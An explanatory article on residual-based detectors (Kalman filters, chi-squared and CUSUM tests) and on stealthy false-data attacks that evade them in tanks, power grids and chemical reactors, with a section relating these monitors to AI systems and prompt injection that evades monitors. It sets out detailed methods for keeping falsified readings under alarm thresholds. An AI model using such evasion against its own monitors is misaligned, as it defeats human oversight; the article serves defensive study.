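# Residual-based attack detectors from control engineering as monitors for manipulated AI inputs

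## How a residual-based detector works

A residual-based detector is a program that monitors the sensor readings of a machine or an industrial process for signs of failure or tampering. It uses a mathematical model of the system to predict each reading before it arrives, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the residual, or the innovation. When nothing is wrong, readings differ from predictions only because of noise, so the residuals are small and show no pattern. The detector raises an alarm if one residual is too large or if many in a row are slightly too large.

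Control engineers developed the method in the 1970s to find broken sensors and actuators (devices that carry out commands, such as valves and pumps). In about 2009 they began to study how well it works against deliberately falsified readings, and they have since proved how much harm an attacker can do before an alarm sounds. Those proofs may also be useful for AI systems, because people manipulate their inputs too.

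The word "residual" has other meanings. Statisticians often reserve it for the error that remains after an estimate has been updated with the new reading, whereas the literature on attack detection uses it for the error before the update. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, the "residual stream" is the running vector of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to, and it is unrelated to the residual of control engineering.

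### One tank and one sensor

Control engineers call any physical system under control a plant. A very simple plant is a water tank with an inlet valve, an outlet pump and one level sensor, which Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, use as a test case. Conservation of mass supplies the model. The level h rises by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the tank's base, so with one reading a second

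h(k+1) = h(k) + (inflow(k) − outflow(k)) / area,

where k counts the seconds. The valve and the pump are each either on or off, and the detector sees the commands that switch them, so it knows both flows.

Suppose the water stands at 500 mm, the valve is open, the pump is off, and the inflow raises the level by 5 mm a second. The model predicts 505 mm for the next reading, but the sensor reports 507 mm. The residual is 2 mm, and the detector has to determine whether that is large.

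In one experiment by Urbina and colleagues, the true level in a tank was 0.5 m, and the attacker made the sensor report 0.1 m so that the controller would keep filling the tank until it overflowed. A level of 0.1 m is ordinary, so a simple check on upper and lower limits could have missed the attack. But the level cannot drop by 0.4 m in one second, so the residual immediately went far over the threshold. Urbina and colleagues also found that models that include the controller's commands detect attacks better than models that only extrapolate from earlier readings.

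### The linear model and the Kalman filter

Most of the theory assumes a plant that changes from one step to the next according to

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k),

and whose sensors report

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k).

Here x is the state, a list of the quantities that determine what the plant does next; u is the list of commands; and y is the list of sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how commands change it, and C which parts of it the sensors measure. The noise term w represents small disturbances inside the plant, and v represents sensor errors. The standard assumption is that both are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), have mean zero, and are independent from one step to the next, with covariance Q for w and R for v. For the tank, x is the level, A and C both equal 1, and B converts flows into millimetres.

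Nobody sees x directly, so the detector needs an estimate of it, x̂. The Kalman filter is the standard way to compute one. In the form that Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use, it consists of one line:

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + L r(k), with r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k).

The filter uses the model to update its old estimate and corrects the result by adding the residual r multiplied by a gain L. The gain is large when the model's predictions are uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy. The best gain is L = APCᵀ(CPCᵀ + R)⁻¹, where P is the covariance of the estimation error x − x̂ after the filter has settled. Engineers compute P once, in advance, by solving an equation in A, C, Q and R.

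If Q = 1 mm² and R = 2 mm² for the tank, then P is 2 mm² and L is one half, so the filter moves its estimate halfway towards each new reading. After the reading of 507 mm, it estimates the level at 506 mm and, with the valve still open, predicts 511 mm for the next second.

This filter is useful because, in normal operation, its residuals are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. They have mean zero because the filter starts from the right average and every noise term averages to zero. They are Gaussian because they are sums of Gaussian terms. They are independent because no other filter predicts better for a linear plant with Gaussian noise. If one residual helped predict the next, a filter that used this information would predict better.

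The tank example shows why successive residuals are uncorrelated. If e(k) is the estimation error, then r(k) = e(k) + v(k) and e(k+1) = ½e(k) + w(k) − ½v(k). An estimate that is too low now will still be partly too low a second later, which adds ½P = 1 mm² to the covariance between successive residuals. Sensor noise that the filter mistakes for a real change subtracts ½R = 1 mm². With a gain of one half, these two contributions cancel exactly.

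The covariance of the residual is Σ = CPCᵀ + R, where CPCᵀ is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the noise of the sensor. In the tank example, Σ is 2 + 2 = 4 mm², so the standard deviation is 2 mm. The residual of 2 mm was therefore ordinary, at one standard deviation from zero.

The detector depends on the nominal model, which describes how the plant behaves when nobody is attacking it. Real plants are seldom quite linear, and their noise is seldom quite Gaussian. In *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, Willsky (1984) treated this as a signal-to-noise problem, in which errors in the model act like a larger Σ and make a real change harder to detect. He was not very worried about the Gaussian assumption. A related method he had worked with, which runs several Kalman filters in parallel and compares their scaled squared residuals, did well in applications whose noise was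 "decidedly non-Gaussian". This suggests that detection can work in practice without Gaussian noise, but the exact false-alarm rates in the next paragraphs do require it.

### The chi-squared test

To judge a residual, the detector first scales it by its normal scatter:

z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k).

With one sensor, z is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. In the tank, a residual of 2 mm gives z = 1 and one of 4 mm gives z = 4. With several sensors, Σ⁻¹ also accounts for correlations between their errors, so a disagreement between two sensors that normally err in the same direction counts for more. The chi-squared detector raises an alarm whenever z(k) exceeds a threshold α.

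The test is named after the chi-squared distribution, which z follows in normal operation. The distribution's mean is m, the number of sensors, and its variance is 2m. Some versions sum z over a window of n steps. Because the residuals are independent, the sum also follows a chi-squared distribution, with mean nm.

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so even a healthy plant will occasionally produce a residual above any finite threshold and set off a false alarm. Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues (2019), in *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection*, note that operators should expect alarms regularly even when nothing is wrong. Operators can control how often this happens by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate and setting α to the value that a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom exceeds with that probability, which any statistics package can compute.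 For the tank, with one reading a second, the calculation is as follows.

| False-alarm rate | Average time between false alarms | Threshold α | Residual that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 seconds | 3.84 | 3.9 mm |
| 1% | 100 seconds | 6.63 | 5.2 mm |
| 0.1% | 17 minutes | 10.83 | 6.6 mm |
| 0.028% | 1 hour | 13.2 | 7.3 mm |

A false alarm rate of 0.1% here means more than 80 false alarms a day. Urbina and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers report the average time between false alarms instead of the rate. They add that even a low rate can be misleading where attacks are rare, since nearly every alarm will then be false. Reducing false alarms also lets larger errors pass undetected. The last column of the table shows that the error that can pass in a single reading nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

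### CUSUM

A chi-squared test at one moment has no memory. A residual just under the threshold counts for nothing, even if a hundred more like it follow. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b).

The total starts at zero. When it exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. At each step, the detector subtracts the allowance b, also called the bias or the drift, to keep ordinary noise from building up.

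The two tests can be compared on the tank, with a threshold of 3.84 for the chi-squared detector, and an allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 3 for the CUSUM. If z stays at exactly 2, which corresponds to a residual of 2.8 mm at every step, the chi-squared detector never raises an alarm, because 2 is less than 3.84. The CUSUM grows by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 at each step. After six steps it reaches 3.0, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it. At the seventh step it reaches 3.5 and raises an alarm.

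In normal operation, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 23 steps, compared with once in 20 for the chi-squared test. Its advantage therefore comes from its memory, not from raising alarms more readily.

A more realistic case than a perfectly steady z is a residual that scatters around 2 mm, one standard deviation, instead of around zero. The average of z then rises from 1 to 2, and the CUSUM's average drift changes from −0.5 to +0.5 per step. The chi-squared test also responds, raising an alarm on about one step in six instead of one in twenty. But each of those alarms looks like any other false alarm, so an operator would have to count them to notice the change, and CUSUM does something like this counting automatically.

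Choosing b and τ takes more work than choosing α. Murguia and Ruths prove that the allowance b should be larger than the number of sensors m. Because z averages m in normal operation, a smaller allowance lets the total climb until it reaches the threshold τ, however high τ is. An allowance only slightly above m makes the test sensitive to small changes, including small errors in the nominal model, but a much larger one can hide an attack.

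There is no simple formula for τ, so Murguia and Ruths use a numerical method. They divide the range from zero to τ into narrow cells, use the chi-squared distribution to compute how likely the total is to move from any cell to any other, and solve a set of linear equations for the average number of steps until the total first exceeds τ. One divided by that number is the false-alarm rate. The engineer adjusts τ until the false-alarm rate is at the desired level. The figure of 23 steps above comes from this calculation.

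In its original form, CUSUM adds up the logarithm of how many times more probable each observation is under a specified fault than under normal operation. This requires a description of the fault. An attacker may produce any sequence, so no such description exists for attacks, and assuming one would leave the detector weak against everything else. The detector therefore uses z, which measures only the distance from normal. Urbina and colleagues similarly use the absolute value of the residual. They also report that the great majority of earlier papers used tests without memory, and suspect that this was because theorems about such tests are easier to prove.

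### A method for failures meets attackers

In *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems*, Mehra and Peschon (1971) proposed finding faults by testing the innovations, or residuals, of a Kalman filter. Willsky credits them with the chi-squared test and with tests for whether the residuals are still independent. By 1975 the field was large enough for a review, and *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* covered methods ranging from filters built to be sensitive to particular failures to statistical tests on innovations. In an early application to aircraft, Bueno, Chow and colleagues tested a detector on a simplified model of the F-8 jet. They described it in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, a status report to NASA on work done in 1975. In 1984 Willsky listed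 uses as varied as tracking vehicles that change course, finding abnormal heart rhythms in electrocardiograms and spotting incidents on freeways.

The F-8 study illustrates what engineers then had in mind. Bueno and colleagues considered four kinds of failure: a momentary jump or a lasting step in either the state or a sensor. They worked out in advance the trace that each would leave in the residuals, and the detector compared the actual residuals with these signatures. In the tank, for example, a sensor that suddenly begins to read 8 mm too high produces average residuals of 8, 4, 2 and 1 mm, because the filter moves halfway towards the false reading each time. A detector can use this pattern to recognise the failure, date it and estimate its size. Bueno and colleagues worried about false alarms, confusing one type of failure with another, and getting the time of a failure wrong, but they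 did not have to worry about failures that adapt to the detector.

Around 2009, researchers began to worry that attackers could avoid detection. That year, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker could feed false readings to the computers that monitor a power grid without triggering the test for bad data. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges by driving their rotors too fast and too slow while the controller it had taken over reported normal operation to the control centre. In 2011, Cárdenas and colleagues studied an attacker who wanted to raise the pressure in a chemical plant's tank to an unsafe level without being detected.

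A fault and an attack can look identical in a single reading. A broken sensor is likely to push the test statistic over the threshold eventually, but an adaptive attacker, who chooses the attack based on knowledge of the detector, can keep the statistic low. Protection against faults may therefore do nothing against attacks. Urbina and colleagues attacked a working water-treatment testbed in which every stage had a backup controller. The backups neither prevented nor detected the attacks, because they were there to take over if a controller failed, and none had.

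This also makes the usual measure of a detector, the share of attacks it catches, unreliable. Urbina and colleagues point out that the score depends on who designs the attacks. Their test would have caught every attack that used random false signals, but none by an attacker who knew the test. It is more informative to measure what the attacker achieves before being detected, such as an error in the estimated state or an overflowing tank.

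Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, distinguish two kinds of attack by their effect on the alarm. A zero-alarm attack keeps the test statistic at or below the threshold at every step. Because a healthy detector raises occasional false alarms, an operator may notice that they have stopped. A hidden attack avoids this by raising alarms at the normal false-alarm rate. Both attacks are stealthy in the broad sense common in the field, meaning that the detector does little or no better than chance against them. The damage each can do depends on the plant and the detector.

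### What the attacker can read and change

Any claim about a detector depends on what the attacker can do, and papers differ considerably in what they assume. Hashemi and colleagues separate the power to view sensor readings from the power to edit them. An attacker who can edit readings but not view them must choose the edits without knowing the true values. An attacker who can view the true readings, and who also knows the model and the filter, can compute the detector's residual in advance. Noise in the plant then gives the defender no protection, because it is no longer unknown to the attacker.

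Many of the theoretical papers assume a worst-case attacker who knows the model, the filter, the test and its threshold, and who can read and alter every sensor in real time. Hardly any real intruder has all this knowledge and access. Murguia and Ruths justify the assumption on the grounds that it gives an upper bound on what any attacker could achieve. However, the bound may be far above the damage a realistic intruder would cause, and the theory does not quantify the difference.

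Besides falsifying sensor readings, an attacker may change a command on its way to the actuator, so that a pump runs although the controller has switched it off, or may take over the controller itself, as Stuxnet did. Urbina and colleagues worked out which attacks can be detected by a monitor on the network that links controllers to sensors and actuators. If any two of the three components (sensors, actuators, controller) are trustworthy, the monitor can detect an attack on the third. If only the sensors are trustworthy, it can still detect attacks, except for a class that uses the internal dynamics of certain plants to leave the readings unchanged. If only the actuators or only the controller can be trusted, an attack may go completely undetected, because false readings can make any bad command look justified.

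The monitor's position also matters. Large plants have a second network that connects the controllers to the control room. Monitors are easier to install there, but a monitor on this network receives only the data the controllers pass on. During the Stuxnet attack, it would have received false but consistent data, and the residuals would have looked normal.

### A limit on every test

So far the attacker has had to evade a particular test, and the defender could respond with a different one. A more general approach is to measure how much the attacked data differ from normal data, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Any stretch of altered data has one probability under the attack and another under normal operation. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over all the data the attack might produce. It is zero if the attack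 leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and it grows as attacked and normal data become easier to tell apart.

The divergence limits how well any test can detect an attack, including tests that nobody has invented. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of an alarm under attack can exceed the probability of a false alarm by at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence. Suppose an attack shifts the average of the tank's residual by 0.4 mm, a fifth of a standard deviation. For Gaussian residuals, D is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, which is 0.02 here, so √(D/2) is 0.1. Any test on a single residual with a false-alarm rate of 5% will therefore detect this attack at most 15% of the time.

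More data raises the ceiling on the gain. Over 25 independent residuals with the same shift, the divergences add up to 0.5, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 50 percentage points. CUSUM has an advantage over a test without memory for the same reason.

Murguia and Ruths cite work that uses the KL divergence in this way to calculate how far an attacker can push the estimated state from the true state, whatever detector the defender runs. Papers of this kind call an attack ε-stealthy if its divergence is at most ε, and a theorem relates ε to the damage for linear plants. Only some papers divide the divergence by the number of time steps, and the order of the two distributions, which affects the result, also varies, so ε values from different papers can't be compared directly.

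### The question for AI monitors

Monitors for AI systems often work similarly. A program may score how unusual a picture is, or how far an agent's next action departs from what its task requires, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Here too, attackers manipulate what the system reads. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or an email so that an AI assistant will follow the planted instructions or accept the planted claims. The attacker may well know about the monitor and write the text to evade it.

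Despite the resemblance, it is unclear whether control engineering's detectors, and the limits engineers have proved for them, still apply to an AI system's input or behaviour. In the tank, the prediction comes from the conservation of mass and the threshold from a known distribution of noise, but no comparable equation predicts the next email an assistant will open. CUSUM needs a sequence of observations, and a single picture provides only one. The KL divergence limit seems easier to apply to AI systems because it requires neither a linear plant nor Gaussian noise, but calculating it requires knowing the distributions of both normal and attacked inputs.

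## Power grids: false readings that agree with each other

An electricity grid has many more meters than its operator needs, and the operator uses the extra readings to catch bad ones. In 2009 three computer scientists proved that false readings of any size can pass this check if they agree with each other as real readings would.

### How an operator checks the meters

A transmission grid consists of lines and buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Meters measure the power flowing along lines and entering or leaving at buses, and send the readings to a control centre. Software uses these readings to estimate the state of the grid. In the simplest model, the state is a list of voltage angles. The voltage at each bus oscillates, and its angle is how far it runs ahead of the voltage at a reference bus. The power on a line equals the difference between the angles at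 its two ends, divided by a constant for that line. Engineers call this the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current.

With m meters and n unknown angles, the model is

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x the state and e the meter errors. This is the equation y = Cx + v from the water tank in different letters. The measurement matrix H depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties.

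Because m is larger than n, no state fits all the noisy readings exactly. The estimator chooses the one that fits best by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives accurate meters more weight. The residual is z − Hx̂, and a chi-squared test with m − n degrees of freedom determines whether it is too large. If it is, a common procedure is to discard the meter with the largest residual relative to its normal scatter and estimate again, until the test passes.

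This detector compares the readings with a state it has just fitted to those same readings. Unlike the tank's detector, it makes no forecast. Urbina and colleagues call such a model static because it leaves out the equation for how the state changes over time.

### Three meters

Suppose two lines bring 5 MW and 3 MW into a substation and a third line carries the total away. Error-free meters on the three lines read 5, 3 and 8 MW. The state consists of the two incoming flows, so m is 3, n is 2, and one reading is redundant.

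An attacker now raises the first reading to 6. The readings 6, 3 and 8 don't add up, and least squares spreads the 1 MW discrepancy equally over the three meters. The fitted flows are 5.67, 2.67 and 8.33, each 1/3 MW from its reading, so the length of the residual is √(3 × (1/3)²), or about 0.58 MW. If the meters normally err by 0.1 MW, a threshold of about 0.20 MW gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the test raises an alarm. But it can't identify which reading is false, because all three residuals are the same size.

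If the attacker raises the first and third readings by 1, the meters read 6, 3 and 9. Since 6 and 3 add up to 9, the residual is zero, and the estimator reports an incoming flow of 6 MW instead of 5 MW.

### The general condition

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen on a grid of any size. Let a be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, because

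(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c.

The new residual, z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), equals the old one, z − Hx̂. In the three-meter case, c is (1, 0) and a is (1, 0, 1).

The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so alarms continue at their normal rate. It is therefore a hidden attack, and lowering the threshold would only produce more false alarms. The proof holds for c of any size.

A residual test misses this attack because z + Hc is exactly what the meters would report if the true state were x + c. The test only checks whether the readings fit the model, and the model allows every possible state, so false readings that match some state go undetected. Power engineers already knew that several related errors could mislead the search for a faulty meter, and they had developed better search methods. But as Liu and colleagues pointed out, these methods still relied on the size of the residual to detect that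 anything was wrong.

### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on five IEEE test systems, which are standard research models of power grids. They assumed that meters measure the power at every bus and at both ends of every line. An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify needs very few, but one limited to an arbitrary set may need most of the meters in the grid. Any m − n + 1 meters are enough.

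| Test grid | State variables (n) | Meters (m) | Meters needed, if well chosen | Meters that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 8 | 27 | 4 | 20 |
| 14 buses | 13 | 54 | 4 | 42 |
| 30 buses | 29 | 112 | 4 | 84 |
| 118 buses | 117 | 490 | 4 | 374 |
| 300 buses | 299 | 1,122 | 4 | 824 |

The number in the fourth column stays at 4 as the grid grows because each angle affects only the meters at or near its own bus, and a larger grid does not have more meters around each bus.

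With those four meters, an attacker can introduce some error, but not necessarily the one they want. To put a chosen error into one chosen state variable of the 300-bus grid, the attacker needed 10 meters or fewer in most cases and 27 at most. Doing this for ten variables at once took 55 to 140 meters. Controlling randomly chosen meters was much less useful. With a random 30% of the meters, an undetectable attack was possible about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time on the 118-bus grid. Even with 700 of the 1,122 meters, the attacker could change only 13 to 16 of the 299 state variables individually without affecting the others.

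In a longer version of the paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) added attacks that satisfy a = Hc only approximately. These enlarge the residual, but by less than the margin operators leave for ordinary meter errors. An attacker can mount them with fewer meters, but the largest error they can cause is limited in proportion to the margin used.

### Protecting some of the meters

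One defense is to protect certain meters with guards, cameras or tamper-proof communication. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) proved that it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of basic measurements, meaning n meters whose readings together determine the whole state.

To stay undetected, an attack must shift the state by some c that leaves every protected reading unchanged. If the protected readings determine the state, the only such c is zero, so no attack can go undetected. If they don't, another state gives the same protected readings, and the attacker can make the grid appear to be in that state. In the three-meter example, the defender must protect at least two meters, and any two will do.

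For the 300-bus grid, this means securing 299 meters. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) notes that a large grid may need several hundred secured meters, and that operators with limited budgets should therefore protect only some of the state variables. If installation takes a long time, securing meters in a random order can leave many variables exposed in the meantime. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), early studies used brute force to find which meters to secure, and Dán and colleagues then proposed a faster greedy algorithm.

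An operator can also install more meters. An attacker then has to falsify more of them, but if all of them are open to tampering, a = Hc still has solutions. Bobba and colleagues suggest verifying some state variables independently of the meters.

### What the attacker has to know

The proof assumes the attacker knows H. In their 2011 paper, Liu and colleagues treated this requirement as a serious obstacle. H changes whenever a line goes out of service, for maintenance or by accident, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also reach meters that are often in protected substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues concluded that the attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids.

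Later work examined how much of H an attacker needs. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model with one flow meter on each line. The angle differences around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero, so each loop provides a check on the flows. The paper proves that the residual test contains no other checks, so any false reading on a line that belongs to no loop will pass.

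An attacker who wants the full range of undetectable attacks therefore needs to know nothing about H except the loops and the relative electrical properties of the lines within them. Li and colleagues add that earlier methods for learning H from past readings typically recovered only a small part of this range, and that in the nonlinear model the correct loops are almost impossible to find from readings alone. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can do harm without the full range.

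### The real grid is nonlinear

The DC model is an approximation. In a real grid, power depends on sines and cosines of the angles and on voltage magnitudes, and many control centres use estimators that account for this. False readings that fit the linear model exactly fit the nonlinear one only roughly, and the mismatch grows with the size of the attack. A nonlinear estimator might therefore catch large attacks.

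In 2011 Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested this on real control-centre software, using a model grid with 27 buses. They first falsified only the reading for a line with a nominal flow of 260 MW. The software missed errors of up to 20 MW, but it detected errors above 30 MW and excluded the meter. They then changed seven readings together, in proportions calculated from the linear model. This raised no bad-data alarm up to 150 MW, more than half the line's nominal flow, and the estimate stayed within about 2 MW of the false value. At 200 MW the estimator failed to find a solution.

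The false state also affected another program in the control centre, which looks for equipment failures that the grid could not withstand. Its warnings rose from 2 to 27 as the attack grew, and an operator might respond to them with real changes to the grid. Teixeira and colleagues caution that their attacker had detailed knowledge of the network and access to several substations, and that someone with such resources could probably find an easier attack.

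An attack that accounts for the nonlinearity can be even harder to detect. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the physically possible readings as a surface in the space of all conceivable readings. The surface is flat in the linear model and curved in the nonlinear one, but in both models the residual measures only how far the readings are from the surface. False readings on the surface therefore pass the test, whether or not the attacker knew the grid's parameters.

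To show that this can happen in practice, Xiao and Weng generated false readings for simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, using past readings and the general form of the power equations but not the parameters of the particular grid. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, genuine readings pass the chi-squared test 95% of the time. In one series of runs, the false readings passed 95.1% of the time, and 92.4% when the falsification was three times as large. A detector that measures how well a neural network can reconstruct the readings did slightly worse, letting through 96.9% and 94.6%. Xiao and Weng point out that such detectors do not use the grid's equations explicitly. The attack was easier to detect when the attacker had less past data, and much easier when the attacker controlled too few meters.

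### Adding the generators to the model

If a detector accepts any readings its model allows, a stricter model should let fewer false readings through. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb, 2025) tests this with a model that combines the nonlinear power equations with the motion of the generators. Its estimator tracks the grid's state over time, as the tank's filter does. The estimated state must also satisfy the power equations at every moment and stay within limits on voltages, generators and lines.

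They simulated the IEEE 39-bus grid for 30 seconds, with an attack starting at 15 seconds. Both of their attackers knew the detector completely and kept its statistic within the threshold. One also kept the estimated state consistent with the grid's equations and operating limits, which the other ignored. The table gives the approximate root-mean-square error of the estimated state for detectors meant to have the same false-alarm rate.

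| Detector | No attack | Attacker ignores the equations | Attacker respects the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Chi-squared | 0.3 | 1.56 | 1.3 |

In simulations with 50 different choices of target, the attacker who ignored the equations violated them as soon as the attack began, so an operator who checks the equations separately would have a second way to detect this attacker. Satisfying the equations removed nearly all of the attack's effect under CUSUM, but only about a fifth of the added error under the chi-squared test.

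The test set-up probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. Noise and imperfect estimates cause small violations of the equations even without an attack, so the operator has to tolerate some. Albustami and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.22, which was also the average violation in normal operation, so genuine readings would often fail the check. When they loosened the tolerance to 0.6, the attacker's effect rose sharply.

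The CUSUM's allowance was 50.14 for 58 measurements, below the minimum that Murguia and Ruths proved. Albustami and colleagues tuned it on recorded residuals, and the CUSUM can have worked only if those residuals were smaller than the assumed noise implies. In that case, the chi-squared threshold, which they took from theory, was looser than necessary, and part of the CUSUM's advantage comes from the tuning.

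They also compared one pooled CUSUM for all measurements with a separate CUSUM for each. The two did about equally well when the attacker controlled a single measurement. When the attacker controlled 50, the error reached about 2 with the pooled CUSUM but only about 0.5 with the separate ones, because pooling let the attacker spread the falsification over many meters. Separate tests require more computation and probably raise more false alarms.

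These results come from one small grid and an attacker who knows everything, so the numbers may not carry over to other grids. The damage in these results depended on which test the operator ran and how strict its threshold was, whereas in the 2009 result the attacker could shift the estimate by any amount at any threshold.

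## Chemical reactors and water plants: how much damage fits under the alarm threshold

The false readings discovered in 2009 pass a power grid's test at any size because the test checks readings only against each other. A detector that also predicts each reading from earlier ones, as the tank's does, raises an alarm at one large error, so the attacker has to introduce many small ones. Researchers working on chemical reactors and water plants have calculated and measured how much harm these small errors can do together.

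### From catching attacks to limiting damage

In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by monitoring the physical process itself. Stuxnet had recently got past antivirus software by exploiting unknown flaws and using stolen security certificates. Cárdenas and colleagues argued that such intruders can hide how they broke in but not what they are trying to do, because harming a plant requires readings or commands that don't match its expected behaviour. They tested their methods on a model of a chemical reactor.

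A patient attacker can partly get around this by staying close to the expected behaviour. Cárdenas and colleagues also studied these stealthy attacks. They are designed to go undetected, so the question is how much damage they can do.

How much damage an attacker can do undetected depends on whether the attack sets off no alarms at all (a zero-alarm attack) or keeps them at their normal rate (a hidden attack). The reachable set is the set of all states such an attacker can push the plant into. If it includes an overflowing tank, the detector cannot rule out an overflow, however many other attacks it catches.

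### A residual held at the threshold

An attacker who can compute the filter's prediction can report that prediction plus some offset, which makes the residual equal to the offset.

In the tank example, the chi-squared test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a threshold of 3.84, so the attacker can hold the residual at √3.84 = 1.96 standard deviations, or 3.9 mm, indefinitely. The CUSUM with an allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 3 permits less in the long run. If its running total starts at zero, the attacker can make z as large as 4.5 in the first step, which raises the total to exactly 3. After that, the total can't grow, so a steady z can't exceed the allowance of 1.5, whatever the threshold is. The residual is then at most √1.5 = 1.22 standard deviations, or 2.4 mm.

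The estimation error e = x − x̂ follows

e(k+1) = Ae(k) − Lr(k) + w(k).

Under this attack, the residual r contains only what the attacker chose, so the filter can't use it to correct the error. In the tank, A is 1 and L is one half, so half of each false residual is added to the error. If the attacker reports levels that are too low, the gap between the true level and the estimate grows by an average of 1.96 mm a second under the chi-squared test and 1.22 mm a second under CUSUM. The gap reaches 300 mm in about two and a half minutes under the chi-squared test and about four minutes under CUSUM.

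The error keeps growing because nothing in this tank brings the level back to where it was. If instead more water flows out when the level is high, so that a tenth of any deviation disappears each second, then A is 0.9. With the same noise as before, the filter's gain is 0.42 and the residual's standard deviation is 1.94 mm. The attacker's contribution to the error then levels off at 16 mm under the chi-squared test and 10 mm under CUSUM. The detector therefore limits the total damage in a stable plant, where disturbances die out by themselves, whereas in the original tank it only limits how fast the damage grows.

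### Three detectors on a chemical reactor

Murguia and Ruths prove a bound of this kind for any stable linear plant. In the long run, a zero-alarm attack can add an error of at most a constant times √α under the chi-squared test, where α is the threshold, and at most the same constant times √b under CUSUM, where b is the allowance. The constant depends on the plant and the filter, but it cancels in the ratio of the chi-squared bound to the CUSUM bound. That ratio is √(α/b), which is 1.6 for the tank.

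Murguia and Ruths simulated a stirred chemical reactor with a heat exchanger. Its state is the product concentration and three temperatures, and three sensors measure all of these except the coolant temperature. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the chi-squared detector's threshold is 9.83. They compared this detector with a CUSUM detector whose allowance was 6, twice the number of sensors, and found a ratio of 1.28.

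A smaller allowance would have given CUSUM a bigger advantage. Murguia and Ruths also calculated thresholds for two smaller allowances, and their formula gives the ratios in the last column.

| CUSUM allowance | CUSUM threshold for 2% false alarms | False-alarm rate in simulation | Chi-squared bound divided by CUSUM bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 12.32 | 1.96% | 1.77 |
| 3.45 | 10.03 | 1.84% | 1.69 |
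| 6.00 | 4.10 | 2.02% | 1.28 |

The smaller allowance needs a higher threshold, which lets the attacker push harder in the first step. With an allowance of 3.15, z can reach 15.5 in that step, compared with 10.1 for an allowance of 6 and 9.83 for the chi-squared test. In a stable plant the effect of this push dies out, but it could matter if a brief disturbance can do harm. An allowance of 3.15 also leaves little margin for error. When Murguia and Ruths set it 5% below the number of sensors, the total kept climbing even without an attack.

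To make the first push as large as possible, the attacker must know the CUSUM's current total. Plants do not normally send this number over the network, and working it out requires every reading since the last reset. Murguia and Ruths count this as a security advantage of CUSUM, although their bounds assume the attacker knows the total.

A third option is to add up z over a sliding window. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, compared windows of 4 and 50 readings with the other two detectors on a version of the same reactor, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. They measured how far the plant itself deviated when the controller acted on a false estimate. This deviation is proportional to the constant residual the attacker can maintain. The table gives that residual as √z, its combined size over the three sensors.

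| Detector | Threshold or allowance | Largest constant residual | Deviation relative to CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, single reading | 7.81 | 2.79 | 1.61 |
| Chi-squared, window of 4 | 21.03 | 2.29 | 1.32 |
| Chi-squared, window of 50 | 179.58 | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| CUSUM | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the thresholds. For a window of ℓ readings with threshold β, the attacker can keep z at β/ℓ, so the residual is √(β/ℓ). Tunga and colleagues print √β/ℓ, which must be a slip because it contradicts their proof that the windowed test approaches CUSUM as the window lengthens.

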